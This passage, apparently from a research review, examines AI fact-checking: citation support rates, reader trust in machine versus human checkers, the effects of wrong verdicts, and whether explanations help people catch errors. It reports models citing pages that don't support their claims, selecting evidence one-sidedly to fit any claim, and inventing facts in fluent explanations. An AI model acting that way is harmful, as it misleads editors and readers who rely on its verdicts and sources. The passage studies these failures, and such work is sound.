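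A model may cite pages that don't support its claims, though citations seem easier to trust than its account of itself because readers can open them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked the citations in research reports by 14 language models, testing whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence citing it. For the leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and more than 80 percent of pages were on topic, but only 39 to 77 percent of pages supported the sentences citing them.

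When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, support fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. They suggest that the models mixed up facts from different pages as they gathered more material. An agent that checks a claim for hours may therefore produce a long list of sources that is less reliable than a short one.

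The method probably makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. It treated a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, and it counted uncertain cases as unsupported. A language model did most of the judging, after the researchers had reviewed 50 to 100 of its decisions. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites much higher rates of supported citations on a different set of 100 research tasks, ranging from 78 percent for OpenAI's research tool to 94 percent for Claude with web search. The rate depends on the task and the scoring, but even at 94 percent, about one citation in 17 is unsupported.

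A citation can also be unfaithful, since a model may take a fact from one page, or from its training data, and cite a different page. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) checked what supported each claim in chatbot answers from donated user conversations and controlled runs. For 30 to 46 percent of claims, the citation directly after the claim supported it. Other citations in the same answer supported some of the rest. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53 percent of claims had support only in pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. At least 15 to 20 percent had no support in any of the pages, and these claims also scored lowest for accuracy.

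The 30 to 46 percent figure covers every claim in an answer, including those with no citation, so it isn't comparable with Onweller and colleagues' figures. It mainly shows an editor that the sources she sees may not be the ones the answer came from. If a link doesn't support a sentence, the sentence may still be true, but she will have to find the evidence herself.

### Is checkable evidence enough?

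An editor who can check the evidence herself may not need a true account of the model's computation. If the health service's definition refutes the waiting-list claim, the claim is false even if the model reached its verdict by a shortcut. Similarly, readers don't need an account of a human fact-checker's instincts if the article gives them the documents.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach. It sets aside whether a justification is faithful and measures how well its readers can tell right answers from wrong ones. Right and wrong answers count equally, so a reader who accepts everything scores 50 percent. Across seven models, justifications from the most accurate ones tended to score among the lowest, mainly because readers had more trouble spotting those models' wrong answers. Rewording the justifications did not help, but adding information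 from an external fact-check did. Most of the readers were language models, and the questions covered mathematics and general knowledge, but the result suggests that outside evidence would help editors more than better wording.

Sound evidence can still mislead if the system selects it one-sidedly. Suppose a minister claims that the government is bringing waiting lists down. A system answers "supported" and cites official figures showing a fall from 7.5 million cases in March to 7.3 million in June. The figures are genuine and the link works, but the explanation omits that the list stood at 6.8 million when the government took office.

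This explanation could pass every test of faithfulness described above, because the system did base its verdict on the March and June figures. Deleting them might make the probability of "supported" fall sharply, and keeping only those figures might leave it almost unchanged. An editor who checked them would also find nothing wrong, because the problem is the missing figure.

We have learned little about such cases from experiments. Bussotti and colleagues left out the AVeriTeC claims labelled as having conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, 6.5 percent of the total, because none of their systems could give that verdict. In the AVeriTeC competition, systems that could give that verdict almost never did so correctly.

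The editor therefore needs a record of what the system searched for and opened, but she can do without a true account of the model's computation. Ordinary software can keep that record automatically, so she doesn't have to rely on the model's description. If the record shows that the system searched only for recent falls in waiting lists, she knows to look for earlier figures. If it shows that the system opened a page with the 6.8 million figure but left the figure out, she knows that the selection went wrong after the search, although the record doesn't show why.

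She can also run the opposite claim through the system, that waiting lists have grown under this government. If it supports that claim too, with equally genuine figures, she knows it has been selecting evidence to fit whichever claim it receives.

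## How do readers respond to a machine's verdict, right or wrong?

Readers who see a "false" label on a post will seldom check it as an editor can, by going through the system's search record or running the opposite claim through it. What they believe therefore depends largely on how they respond to the verdict. Most experiments have tested either whether readers respond differently when a machine made the verdict or how a wrong verdict affects them.

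### Machine or human checker

People may assume that software is more objective and precise than a person, but also that it lacks human judgement. Researchers call these mental shortcuts the positive and negative machine heuristics. In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how the two affect trust. Their experiment was preregistered, meaning that they recorded their plan before collecting data. They showed 291 American adults simulated social media posts with verdicts from either an AI system or human fact-checkers. An evidence-based verdict referred to information that contradicted the post, a feature-based verdict pointed out suspicious wording, and an unexplained verdict just called the post false.

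According to Penn State's *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons*, participants trusted the two kinds of checker about equally because their positive and negative rules of thumb cancelled out. They considered AI good at spotting telltale wording, and people better at comparing evidence from several sources. They also preferred some explanation to none. They found evidence-based verdicts easier to understand than feature-based ones, but the evidence-based verdicts were more likely to make them think about the judgement that machines lack. Evidence-based explanations, which editors need most, may therefore also remind readers of their doubts about AI.

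Readers may still have a modest preference for one kind of checker. The experiment had roughly 145 people for each kind, so it could easily have missed a difference of less than a third of a standard deviation. It also used only six headlines.

In *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?*, Wang and Ophir (2026) tested fact-checks of political influencers who attack news outlets on social media. The 526 participants did not find a fact-check more convincing when it came from AI, even if they strongly believed that machines are objective. Whether they shared the influencer's political identity mattered more, affecting how accurate they thought the post was, how credible they found the fact-checker and how much they trusted the outlet. When the fact-check explained how the checker had worked, people on opposite sides came closer to agreeing on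 the checker's credibility, though not necessarily about the post.

Other researchers have compared AI and human fact-checkers, with different results. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) reports three experiments in which some participants learned that AI had written a fact-check or retrieved one written by a person. *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI* (Zhang, Fang and Pan, 2026) adds a third option, people and AI working together. *AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes two experiments by Thatcher, Shan and Wattal in the United States and Britain.

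| Experiment | Participants | Outcome | AI compared with human checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | 291 | Trust in the checker | About equal |
| Wang and Ophir | 526 | Effectiveness of the fact-check | AI no more effective |
| Chae and Tewksbury | 3,978 | Telling true claims from false ones | Fact-checks still worked when people knew about the AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | 480 | Perceived quality | AI lower, people and AI together higher |
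| University of Colorado Boulder | 370 | Belief in false news | AI more effective, mainly among progressives |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A person can rate an AI fact-check as poor and still believe the claim less after reading it. The results by party are harder to reconcile. Thatcher and colleagues found that AI had an advantage mainly among progressives, while conservatives responded about equally to both kinds of checker and gave more weight to the news source's reputation. But Chae and Tewksbury found that Republicans sometimes saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew AI had been involved.

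Timing may explain part of this difference, because Thatcher and colleagues ran their experiments during the 2020 and 2022 news cycles, when few participants would have thought of a chatbot when they read "AI fact-checker". Chae and Tewksbury's sample was also more than ten times as large, which makes their result the best evidence here that naming AI as the checker does little to reduce a fact-check's effect. None of these comparisons suggests that the label matters as much as whether the verdict is right.

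### ChatGPT and 40 headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of wrong verdicts. They showed 40 real political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each set, one group saw no fact-checks, a second saw ChatGPT 3.5's reply under every headline, a third could click to see the reply, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by people.

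ChatGPT, which had no web search, called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, calling three true and four false and expressing uncertainty about 13.

DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines a person believes minus the share of false ones. Someone who believes 12 of the 20 true headlines and six of the 20 false ones scores 60 − 30 = 30 points. Compared with people who saw no fact-checks, those who saw ChatGPT's reply under every headline scored 4.5 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance, and those who saw the human fact-checks scored 18.1 points higher.

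When the researchers separated the headlines by verdict, they found two harmful effects. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had labeled false was 12.75 points lower than among people who saw no fact-checks. Belief in the two false headlines that got an uncertain verdict was 9.12 points higher.

These effects account for most of the fall in discernment (3.46 of the 4.5 points). Belief in four of the 20 true headlines fell by 12.75 points, which lowered average belief in true headlines by 2.55 points. Belief in two of the 20 false headlines rose by 9.12 points, which raised average belief in false headlines by 0.91 points. DeVerna and colleagues report no significant fall in belief in the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT got right, so participants got little benefit to offset the harm. But the harmful effects come from an exploratory analysis of only six headlines, and other headlines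 might have given different results.

Participants who saw the human fact-checks weren't told that a person had written them, so their responses don't show that readers prefer human checkers. The human fact-checks were also always right, stated the verdict plainly and commented on the publisher's reputation, while ChatGPT was unsure about most true headlines. The researchers also added the group that saw human fact-checks a year after the other groups, at the reviewers' request.

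Participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's reply looked at it for slightly more than half of the headlines. They were about 29 points more likely to believe a false headline when they looked at the reply than when they didn't, even though the reply correctly called it false. They may have looked mainly when they already believed the headline and then ignored the answer, so the difference doesn't show that the reply convinced them the headline was true.

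DeVerna himself told PsyPost that the experiment used an outdated version of ChatGPT and showed participants only one response per headline (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*). The experiment is best read as showing how people responded to a weak, uncertain fact-checker in 2023.

### Chatbots that lean left or right

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested much stronger chatbots in live conversation. They built two from OpenAI's GPT 5.1, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Each could search the web, but only news sites on its own side, and they instructed it to reflect that side's principles. Both also had to cite a fact-checking source such as Snopes or Reuters Fact Check where possible.

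In the first experiment, 412 Americans each rated their trust in eight political headlines from 1 to 5. They then questioned one chatbot about four headlines and a second chatbot about the other four, and rated each headline again after at least one exchange. In the second experiment, 293 people chose one of the two chatbots and used it for all eight headlines. The researchers did not tell participants that the chatbots were slanted, but they listed typical sources for each, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Most participants recognised the slant.

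Each chatbot had to begin its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". The ratings measure how much people trusted the headline, which shows how far they adopted the chatbot's verdict.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Average change, experiment 1 | Average change, experiment 2 | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 | 0.47 and 0.54 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 | 0.37 and 0.41 |
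| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 | 0.37 and 0.42 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 | 0.19 and 0.14 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 | — |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 | — |

The effect sizes are values of Cliff's delta, shown without their signs. If you pick one rating from before the conversations and one from after at random, Cliff's delta is the chance that the later rating is higher minus the chance that it is lower. It is 0 if the two are equally likely and 1 if the later rating is always higher. The value of 0.47 means that the later rating is higher 47 percentage points more often than it is lower. He and colleagues describe the effects of correct verdicts as medium to large and those of wrong verdicts as small to medium.

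When the chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point, roughly as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. Participants apparently did little to discount this kind of mistake, but they were more resistant when the chatbot endorsed a false headline.

The comparison between right and wrong verdicts is inexact because the researchers did not choose which headlines the chatbots got wrong. The chatbots may have failed on headlines with confusing evidence, and people might also have been quicker to doubt those headlines. Participants also trusted true headlines more at the start, so those ratings could fall further. Mistakes were fairly rare, so the averages for wrong verdicts come from far fewer conversations than those for correct ones.

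The chatbot's political slant made little difference. Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones among both liberals and conservatives, even when the chatbot leaned the other way. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose more when the participant and chatbot were on the same side, but the difference was small (Cliff's delta 0.11). Slant had a larger effect for true headlines that were politically distant from the participant. For those, a chatbot that seemed politically distant raised trust less than one that seemed closer to the middle (Cliff's delta 0.27). The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines.

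This doesn't show how people would respond to a chatbot whose politics often changed its verdicts. The left-leaning chatbot labelled 88 to 91 percent of headlines correctly, and the right-leaning one 80 to 91 percent, depending on the experiment and whether the headlines were true or false. Their slant mainly affected their sources and framing. The requirement to cite fact-checkers probably kept the verdicts accurate, since all the false headlines and 38 percent of the true ones came from fact-checking organisations. A partisan chatbot without that requirement might make more mistakes, and readers who accept correct verdicts from a chatbot with opposing politics might accept wrong ones too.

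Most liberals and conservatives who could choose a chatbot picked the one that matched their politics. In the second experiment, 88.8 percent of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Among moderates, 75.4 percent chose the left-leaning one.

### Why the results differ from those of 2024

In both experiments, wrong verdicts misled people, but only He and colleagues found a clear overall benefit. They suggest three reasons for the difference: their chatbots had web search and instructions written for fact-checking, their headlines were all from the previous six months, and participants could ask questions instead of reading a fixed reply.

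A rough calculation shows how much accuracy alone could matter. Suppose people respond to each verdict as they did in He and colleagues' first experiment. If a chatbot calls 88 percent of true headlines true and the rest false, average trust in true headlines changes by

0.88 × 0.93 − 0.12 × 0.96 = +0.70

ChatGPT called only 15 percent of the true headlines true in DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, and 20 percent false. Those verdicts would change average trust by

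0.15 × 0.93 − 0.20 × 0.96 = −0.05

The other 65 percent were uncertain. If people responded to them as they did to "unverifiable" in He and colleagues' two experiments, the total would be between −0.46 and +0.07. A large benefit would disappear or turn into harm, even if readers were just as willing to follow the chatbot.

Accuracy can't explain the results for false headlines, however, because ChatGPT judged 90 percent of them correctly. Part of the reason may be that DeVerna and colleagues' participants could answer only yes or no when asked whether they believed a headline, so someone who already disbelieved it couldn't show that a fact-check had made her more certain. On a five-point scale, she could have moved from 2 to 1. The human fact-checks also left belief in false headlines largely unchanged, which fits this explanation.

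The study design used by He and colleagues may also have exaggerated the changes in ratings. Participants rated a headline, talked to a chatbot about it and rated it again, so they could easily guess that the researchers were looking for changes of mind. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, which would have shown how much ratings change anyway.

### Detail and tone

An answer's style can change its effect on readers even when its verdict stays the same. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) varied the detail and tone of AI answers in a preregistered experiment with 304 Americans. Brief answers contained one fact and one citation, while detailed ones had at least two facts, two citations and two statistics. The tone was neutral, hesitant (with words like "might") or highly confident (with words like "undoubtedly").

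Each participant judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. For a claim, they moved a slider between 0 (certainly false) and 100 (certainly true), read the AI's answer, and moved the slider again. They could not leave the slider at 50, so they had to lean one way. For an opinion, they used the same slider to show how much they agreed.

Neutral answers moved people an average of 15.6 points towards the AI's position, compared with 13.2 for highly confident answers and 10.6 for hesitant ones. In the researchers' statistical model, more detail added another 3.7 points. The odds that someone would switch sides were about twice as high with neutral answers as with hesitant ones, and more than twice as high with detailed answers as with brief ones. Highly confident answers did not significantly increase switching, so they may strengthen existing views more than they change minds.

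The AI was always right on the factual claims, and participants' accuracy rose from 63.3 to 80 percent. But participants didn't know it was always right, and the wording of its answers didn't depend on how strong the evidence was. A wrong answer with two statistics might therefore also persuade more people than a wrong answer with one fact, although the experiment didn't test this. Other researchers test whether different explanations help people catch errors.

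The evidence on how readers respond to uncertainty is mixed. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, uncertain verdicts from ChatGPT made people more likely to believe false headlines. In He and colleagues' experiments, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines but had opposite effects on true ones. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people moved away from the AI's position after about 23 percent of hesitant answers, compared with about 17.5 percent of neutral or highly confident ones.

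Wording may explain some of this. ChatGPT's uncertain replies often began with "It is possible that", which a reader could take as mild support for the headline, while "unverifiable" is more like a mild warning.

### How often people change their minds

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets, including judgements of news headlines, deepfake videos and medical images, to study what people do when they disagree with AI. When the AI was right and the person's first answer was wrong, people adopted the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong and the person was right, people kept their own answer 80 percent of the time.

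These results make overreliance look less common than the headline experiments might suggest. The AI correctly contradicted people in 21 percent of all cases, and they ignored it in 66 percent of those, so they missed useful advice in about 14 percent of all cases. It wrongly contradicted them in 13 percent of all cases, and they switched to its answer in 20 percent of those, so it misled them in less than 3 percent of all cases. People therefore missed good advice about five times as often as they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

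But people weren't good at telling which advice to ignore. They mostly kept their first answers whether the AI was right or wrong, which protected them when they had been right to begin with. Wu and colleagues found that people with weaker initial beliefs moved further towards the AI's position. Readers often have no firm view of a subject in the news to protect them, so they may follow a chatbot more readily than a doctor would when examining a familiar kind of image.

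### Tainted truth and implied truth

A wrong warning can make people trust accurate information less. Researchers call this the tainted truth effect, and it appeared in both headline experiments. If a system labels the correct figure for hospital waiting lists "false", a reader may doubt the figure even when she later sees it in an official report.

Putting warnings on only some false claims can also mislead, because people may take the absence of a warning as a sign that a claim is true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *The Implied Truth Effect* with 5,271 Americans, who each rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. Some participants saw warnings on half of the false headlines. Compared with people who saw no warnings, they rated the headlines with warnings as somewhat less accurate and the rest, including the other false ones, as more accurate.

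Pennycook and colleagues argue that this can be a reasonable inference. Suppose a reader expects a share t of headlines to be true, and thinks that a false headline has a chance c of getting a warning and a true one never gets one. When she sees a headline without a warning, the chance that it is true is

t ÷ (t + (1 − t) × (1 − c))

If a reader expects half of all headlines to be true and thinks that checkers catch 10 percent of the false ones, a missing warning raises the chance that a headline is true from 50 to 53 percent in her eyes. If she thinks they catch 40 percent, it rises to 63 percent, and at 90 percent it rises to 91 percent. Automation could make this problem worse, because a reader might well assume that software examines every post, which nobody expects of a small team of fact-checkers. If the software catches far fewer false claims than she thinks, she will put too much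 faith in the ones it misses.

Labelling true headlines as well can solve the problem, because a missing label then means only that nobody has checked the headline. Pennycook and colleagues tested this with another 1,568 people, who said which headlines they would consider sharing. When only warnings were used, people became more willing to share headlines that had no warning. When some true headlines also carried a "TRUE" label, this effect disappeared and even reversed slightly.

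"True" labels could also make up for some of the damage from wrong warnings. In the earlier example of a newsroom with 1,000 claims, the system correctly flagged 90 false claims and wrongly flagged 90 true ones. If readers responded as they did in He and colleagues' first experiment, the correct warnings would lower trust in false claims by a total of 90 × 0.78 = 70 points, and the wrong warnings would lower trust in true claims by 90 × 0.96 = 86 points. A system that published only warnings would do slightly more harm than good by this measure.

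If it also labelled the other 820 claims "true", it would be right about 810 of them and raise trust in those by 810 × 0.93 = 753 points. It would also label ten false claims "true", raising trust in them by about 5 points. This calculation assumes that every change in trust matters equally, although one false claim about a medicine could do more damage than doubts about dozens of harmless true ones. It also assumes that people respond to a label as strongly as to a conversation. Still, it shows why a system that can identify true claims should label them.

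### Paid participants and immediate answers

Most of these experiments recruited people through online panels that pay participants. Panels can match a country's mix of ages, genders and political parties, but not necessarily its attitudes to AI or its interest in checking the news. In Wu and colleagues' sample, 84.7 percent had at least a bachelor's degree and 94.1 percent had at least moderate trust in AI. The researchers excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Because the AI was always right about those claims, this rule was more likely to remove people who ignored its answers, so the experiment may slightly overstate the AI's influence.

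Paying participants also makes them more attentive. In the study by He and colleagues, participants had to have at least one exchange with a chatbot about every headline, but someone scrolling through a social media feed can ignore both the headline and the chatbot. Even among DeVerna and colleagues' paid participants, when given the choice, about half opened most of the fact-checks and the other half opened only a few.

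The experiments also remove much of what people normally use to judge a claim. Participants typically see a headline, a picture and perhaps an opening sentence, but not the full article, the friend who shared it or the replies. With so little else to go on, they may rely more on the verdict than they would at home. Outside the experiment, a friend's endorsement or an angry thread could also make a correct verdict less effective. The experiments can't show which of these effects would matter more.

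Participants also usually answer moments after seeing the verdict. He and colleagues note that corrections can have modest effects and may not eliminate false beliefs in the long term. A one-point change straight after a conversation is therefore weak evidence of what someone will believe a month later, when they see the headline again without a label.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), a study from the MIT Media Lab, had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged a set of items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items without help. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21 percent while they had the chatbot's help, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 percent lower in the fourth week than at the start. With so few participants,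 the true size of that fall is uncertain, but they had clearly not learned to do the checking themselves.

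## Do explanations and evidence help people catch a wrong verdict?

An explanation should help readers reject a wrong verdict, because it gives them something to check. But it could also make a wrong verdict more convincing, because a language model can write a fluent defence of almost anything. To test this, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong verdicts, vary the explanations or the evidence, and count how often people accept the right verdicts and the wrong ones.

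### ChatGPT's explanations against Wikipedia passages

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test in which 80 crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online) each judged 20 claims. The claims came from a collection of statements that people had written to fool others, using Wikipedia, and half were true. The crowdworkers were split into five groups of 16. One group saw only the claims. Three others also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a ChatGPT explanation based on those paragraphs, or both. The last group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

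People were right 59 percent of the time without help, 73 percent with the paragraphs and 74 percent with a single explanation. They were also faster with the explanation, taking about one minute per claim instead of the two and a half they took with the paragraphs. But ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, was right about only 78 percent of the claims, and the averages don't show how people did on the claims it got wrong.

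| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both verdicts | 73% | 56% |

Wrong explanations led people to make more mistakes, but didn't cause all of them. People who read a wrong explanation got 65 percent of answers wrong, about 14 points more than the 51 percent among people who saw only the claim. People spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they seldom noticed a problem.

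When people did catch an error, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false but wrote that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. A reader can catch that mistake without knowing anything about Hughes. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so readers would have this clue less often.

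Seeing explanations for both verdicts raised readers' accuracy from 35 to 56 percent on the claims ChatGPT got wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 percent on those ChatGPT got right. Readers had to choose between two arguments, and the wrong one could be persuasive. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for games won, ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth in one explanation and made up the third-place ranking in the other. Sometimes ChatGPT failed to argue its assigned side, and both explanations supported the same answer. That helped readers, but a better model might argue the wrong side more convincingly.

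*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect from a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. Explanations made people more likely to adopt Theta's answers, right or wrong. People without an explanation still saw Theta's answer, so the increase must come from the explanation. In Si and colleagues' experiment, some of the increase could have come from seeing a verdict at all.

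Kim and colleagues also found that people adopted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when they saw no explanation. But only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not put them there deliberately, so those three questions may have differed in other ways.

### Crowdworkers and journalists

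Professionals might be harder to mislead. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 406 crowdworkers with 27 journalists. Each participant rated the truthfulness of eight news items, judging each one before and after seeing a simulated AI system's rating of it. Some participants saw only the system's rating, while others also saw either highlighted passages and a readability score or a short written explanation. People wrote these explanations, drawing on published fact-checks, to represent what a future system might produce.

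With the system's help, the crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73 to 82 percent, while the journalists' rose only from 88 to 89 percent. The system was right about six of the eight items, or 75 percent. A journalist who is already more accurate than the system would have done worse by following all of its ratings, and she gains only if she can tell which ones to adopt.

Written explanations brought the crowdworkers close to the journalists, with no significant difference between the two groups. But only ten journalists saw those explanations, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The type of explanation had no clear effect on the journalists' accuracy.

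Schmitt and colleagues deliberately gave the wrong rating to two items that were clearly true or clearly false, so that the errors would be easier to spot. Both groups agreed with the system less often on these items, and journalists agreed with it much less than crowdworkers did. The researchers report that written explanations also led to blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. Errors about borderline items would probably get past more people, including journalists.

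*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion. Explanations made the system seem more useful and easier to understand but did not consistently improve performance. The paper is a second analysis of the same experiment. Both papers report 600 recruits, 167 exclusions, the same three versions of the system and identical test statistics, so they count as one piece of evidence.

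In the later paper, accuracy also varied more from person to person with written explanations. About 69 percent of participants' answers on how they judge an article mentioned the reputation or credibility of its source. Among people who saw only a rating, 20.3 percent asked for an explanation of it, compared with 8.3 percent of those who had a written one. Some people wanted explanations, and providing them met that demand, even though they didn't reliably help people reach the right answer.

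### Eight claims with the evidence on screen

Warren and colleagues recruited 208 native English speakers online for the 2026 experiment that included the windmill claim. Every participant saw eight claims, each with a verdict, a certainty score and two documents of evidence that opened on the same screen. Four of the verdicts were right and four were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the uncertainty, and a third saw no explanation. Participants imagined that their job was to release assessments of claims, and chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

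| | All | No written explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted right verdicts | 73.4% | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Adopted wrong verdicts | 35.7% | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 64% | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People adopted right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. But the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. People adopted wrong verdicts four percentage points more often with an explanation of the verdict than without one. Each rate is based on about 276 decisions, so the margin of error on the difference is at least eight points either way. The data are therefore consistent with an increase of ten points,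 not far below the 14 points in Si and colleagues' experiment.

Written explanations did reduce the share of participants who opened every document, from 83 percent to between 55 and 57 percent. The explanations quoted the documents, so some readers may have felt they had seen enough. Others used the explanations to find mistakes. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic." Participants who trusted the system more tended to use the evidence less, although the correlation was weak (−0.29).

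Certainty scores had a clearer effect. People adopted 62.6 percent of verdicts with a score above 50 percent and 46.5 percent of those with a lower score. Warren and colleagues had made high scores equally common on right and wrong verdicts, so the score gave no information about whether a verdict was right. An overconfident system could mislead people in the same way.

The experiment is of limited use as a guide for newsrooms because Warren and colleagues hid the names of the sources and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Participants still tried to guess the sources from the language and format, and some gave more credit to documents with statistics in them. If the names had been visible, people might have caught more errors that came from a poor source, or accepted more that came from a famous one.

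Half of the verdicts were wrong, far more than an editor would tolerate in a tool used every day. Anyone who noticed two or three errors had good reason to check the rest. If a tool is right 19 times out of 20, its users may stop opening the evidence and could then adopt more than 36 percent of its wrong verdicts.

Participants also had only five minutes per claim, after which the evidence and explanation disappeared. The researchers added this limit after a small pilot, in which people read the evidence at length and paid little attention to the AI. The limit probably cut off few participants, since the average session lasted 30 minutes including the questionnaire, or less than four minutes per claim. But the evidence for each claim was two short documents, which are much quicker to read than the evidence for most fact-checks. An editor working through a long report might rely more on the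 explanation.

In the same trial, participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research, instead of between "true" and "false". Someone who chose more research on a wrong verdict may have spotted the error or may just have been unsure, so the 64 percent of wrong verdicts that people declined to use may include errors they had not recognised. The trial used eight claims in total, so each combination of right or wrong verdict and high or low certainty was tested on only two claims.

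### From adoption rates to published errors

An editor cares less about the share of wrong verdicts that people adopt than about the share of adopted verdicts that are wrong, because those are the ones that reach the public. If a system is right with probability a, and people adopt right verdicts at rate r and wrong ones at rate w, that share is

(1 − a) × w ÷ ((1 − a) × w + a × r)

With Warren and colleagues' overall rates, r is 0.734 and w is 0.357. For a system that is right 90 percent of the time, the share is

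0.1 × 0.357 ÷ (0.1 × 0.357 + 0.9 × 0.734) = 0.0357 ÷ 0.6963 = 5.1 percent

| System's accuracy | Right verdicts adopted, out of 1,000 verdicts | Wrong verdicts adopted | Share of adopted verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 727 | 4 | 0.5% |
| 90% | 661 | 36 | 5% |
| 60% | 441 | 143 | 24% |
| 50% | 367 | 179 | 33% |

If the system is 90 percent accurate, users who adopted every verdict would pass on errors 10 percent of the time. Checking this much roughly halves that rate. Users also send 303 of every 1,000 verdicts for more research, and 239 of those are correct. At 60 percent accuracy, nearly a quarter of the adopted verdicts are wrong even after people have looked at the evidence. The system's accuracy affects the result far more than any difference between the explanations in this experiment.

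These figures assume adoption rates stay the same whatever the system's accuracy, which is unlikely. Suppose users of the 90 percent system come to trust it and adopt 95 percent of its right verdicts and 70 percent of its wrong ones. The share of adopted verdicts that are wrong then rises from 5 to about 8 percent. Better systems would still lead to fewer published errors, but their users would catch a smaller proportion of the systems' errors.

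### Why the findings conflict

Explanations increased overreliance in two of these experiments and made no clear difference in Warren and colleagues'. One possible reason is that an explanation can affect two separate things: how readily people adopt verdicts in general, and how well they tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Berger and colleagues separate the two with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. The ability to tell right from wrong is

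d′ = z(r) − z(w)

where z converts each adoption rate into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means that people adopt right and wrong verdicts equally often. The second measure is

c = −½ × (z(r) + z(w))

and is negative when people lean towards adopting verdicts. Applying both formulas to the average adoption rates gives a rough comparison of two of the experiments.

| Experiment and what people saw | Right verdicts adopted | Wrong verdicts adopted | d′ | c |
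|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, explanation only | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Si and colleagues, explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Warren and colleagues, no written explanation | 73% | 36% | 0.98 | −0.12 |
| Warren and colleagues, explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 0.98 | −0.22 |
| Warren and colleagues, explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 1.03 | −0.05 |

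People given an explanation and the evidence were about as good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones in one experiment as in the other. The experiments differed more in how readily people adopted verdicts. Si and colleagues' participants had to answer true or false, so someone with no idea would probably go along with ChatGPT. Warren and colleagues' participants could ask for more research instead, which alone could explain much of the gap between 57 and 36 percent.

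The table also suggests that Warren and colleagues' explanations did little to improve people's judgement, since d′ hardly changed. Si and colleagues' participants seem to have judged better with the paragraphs than with the explanation alone, but with 16 people per group, that difference could be due to chance.

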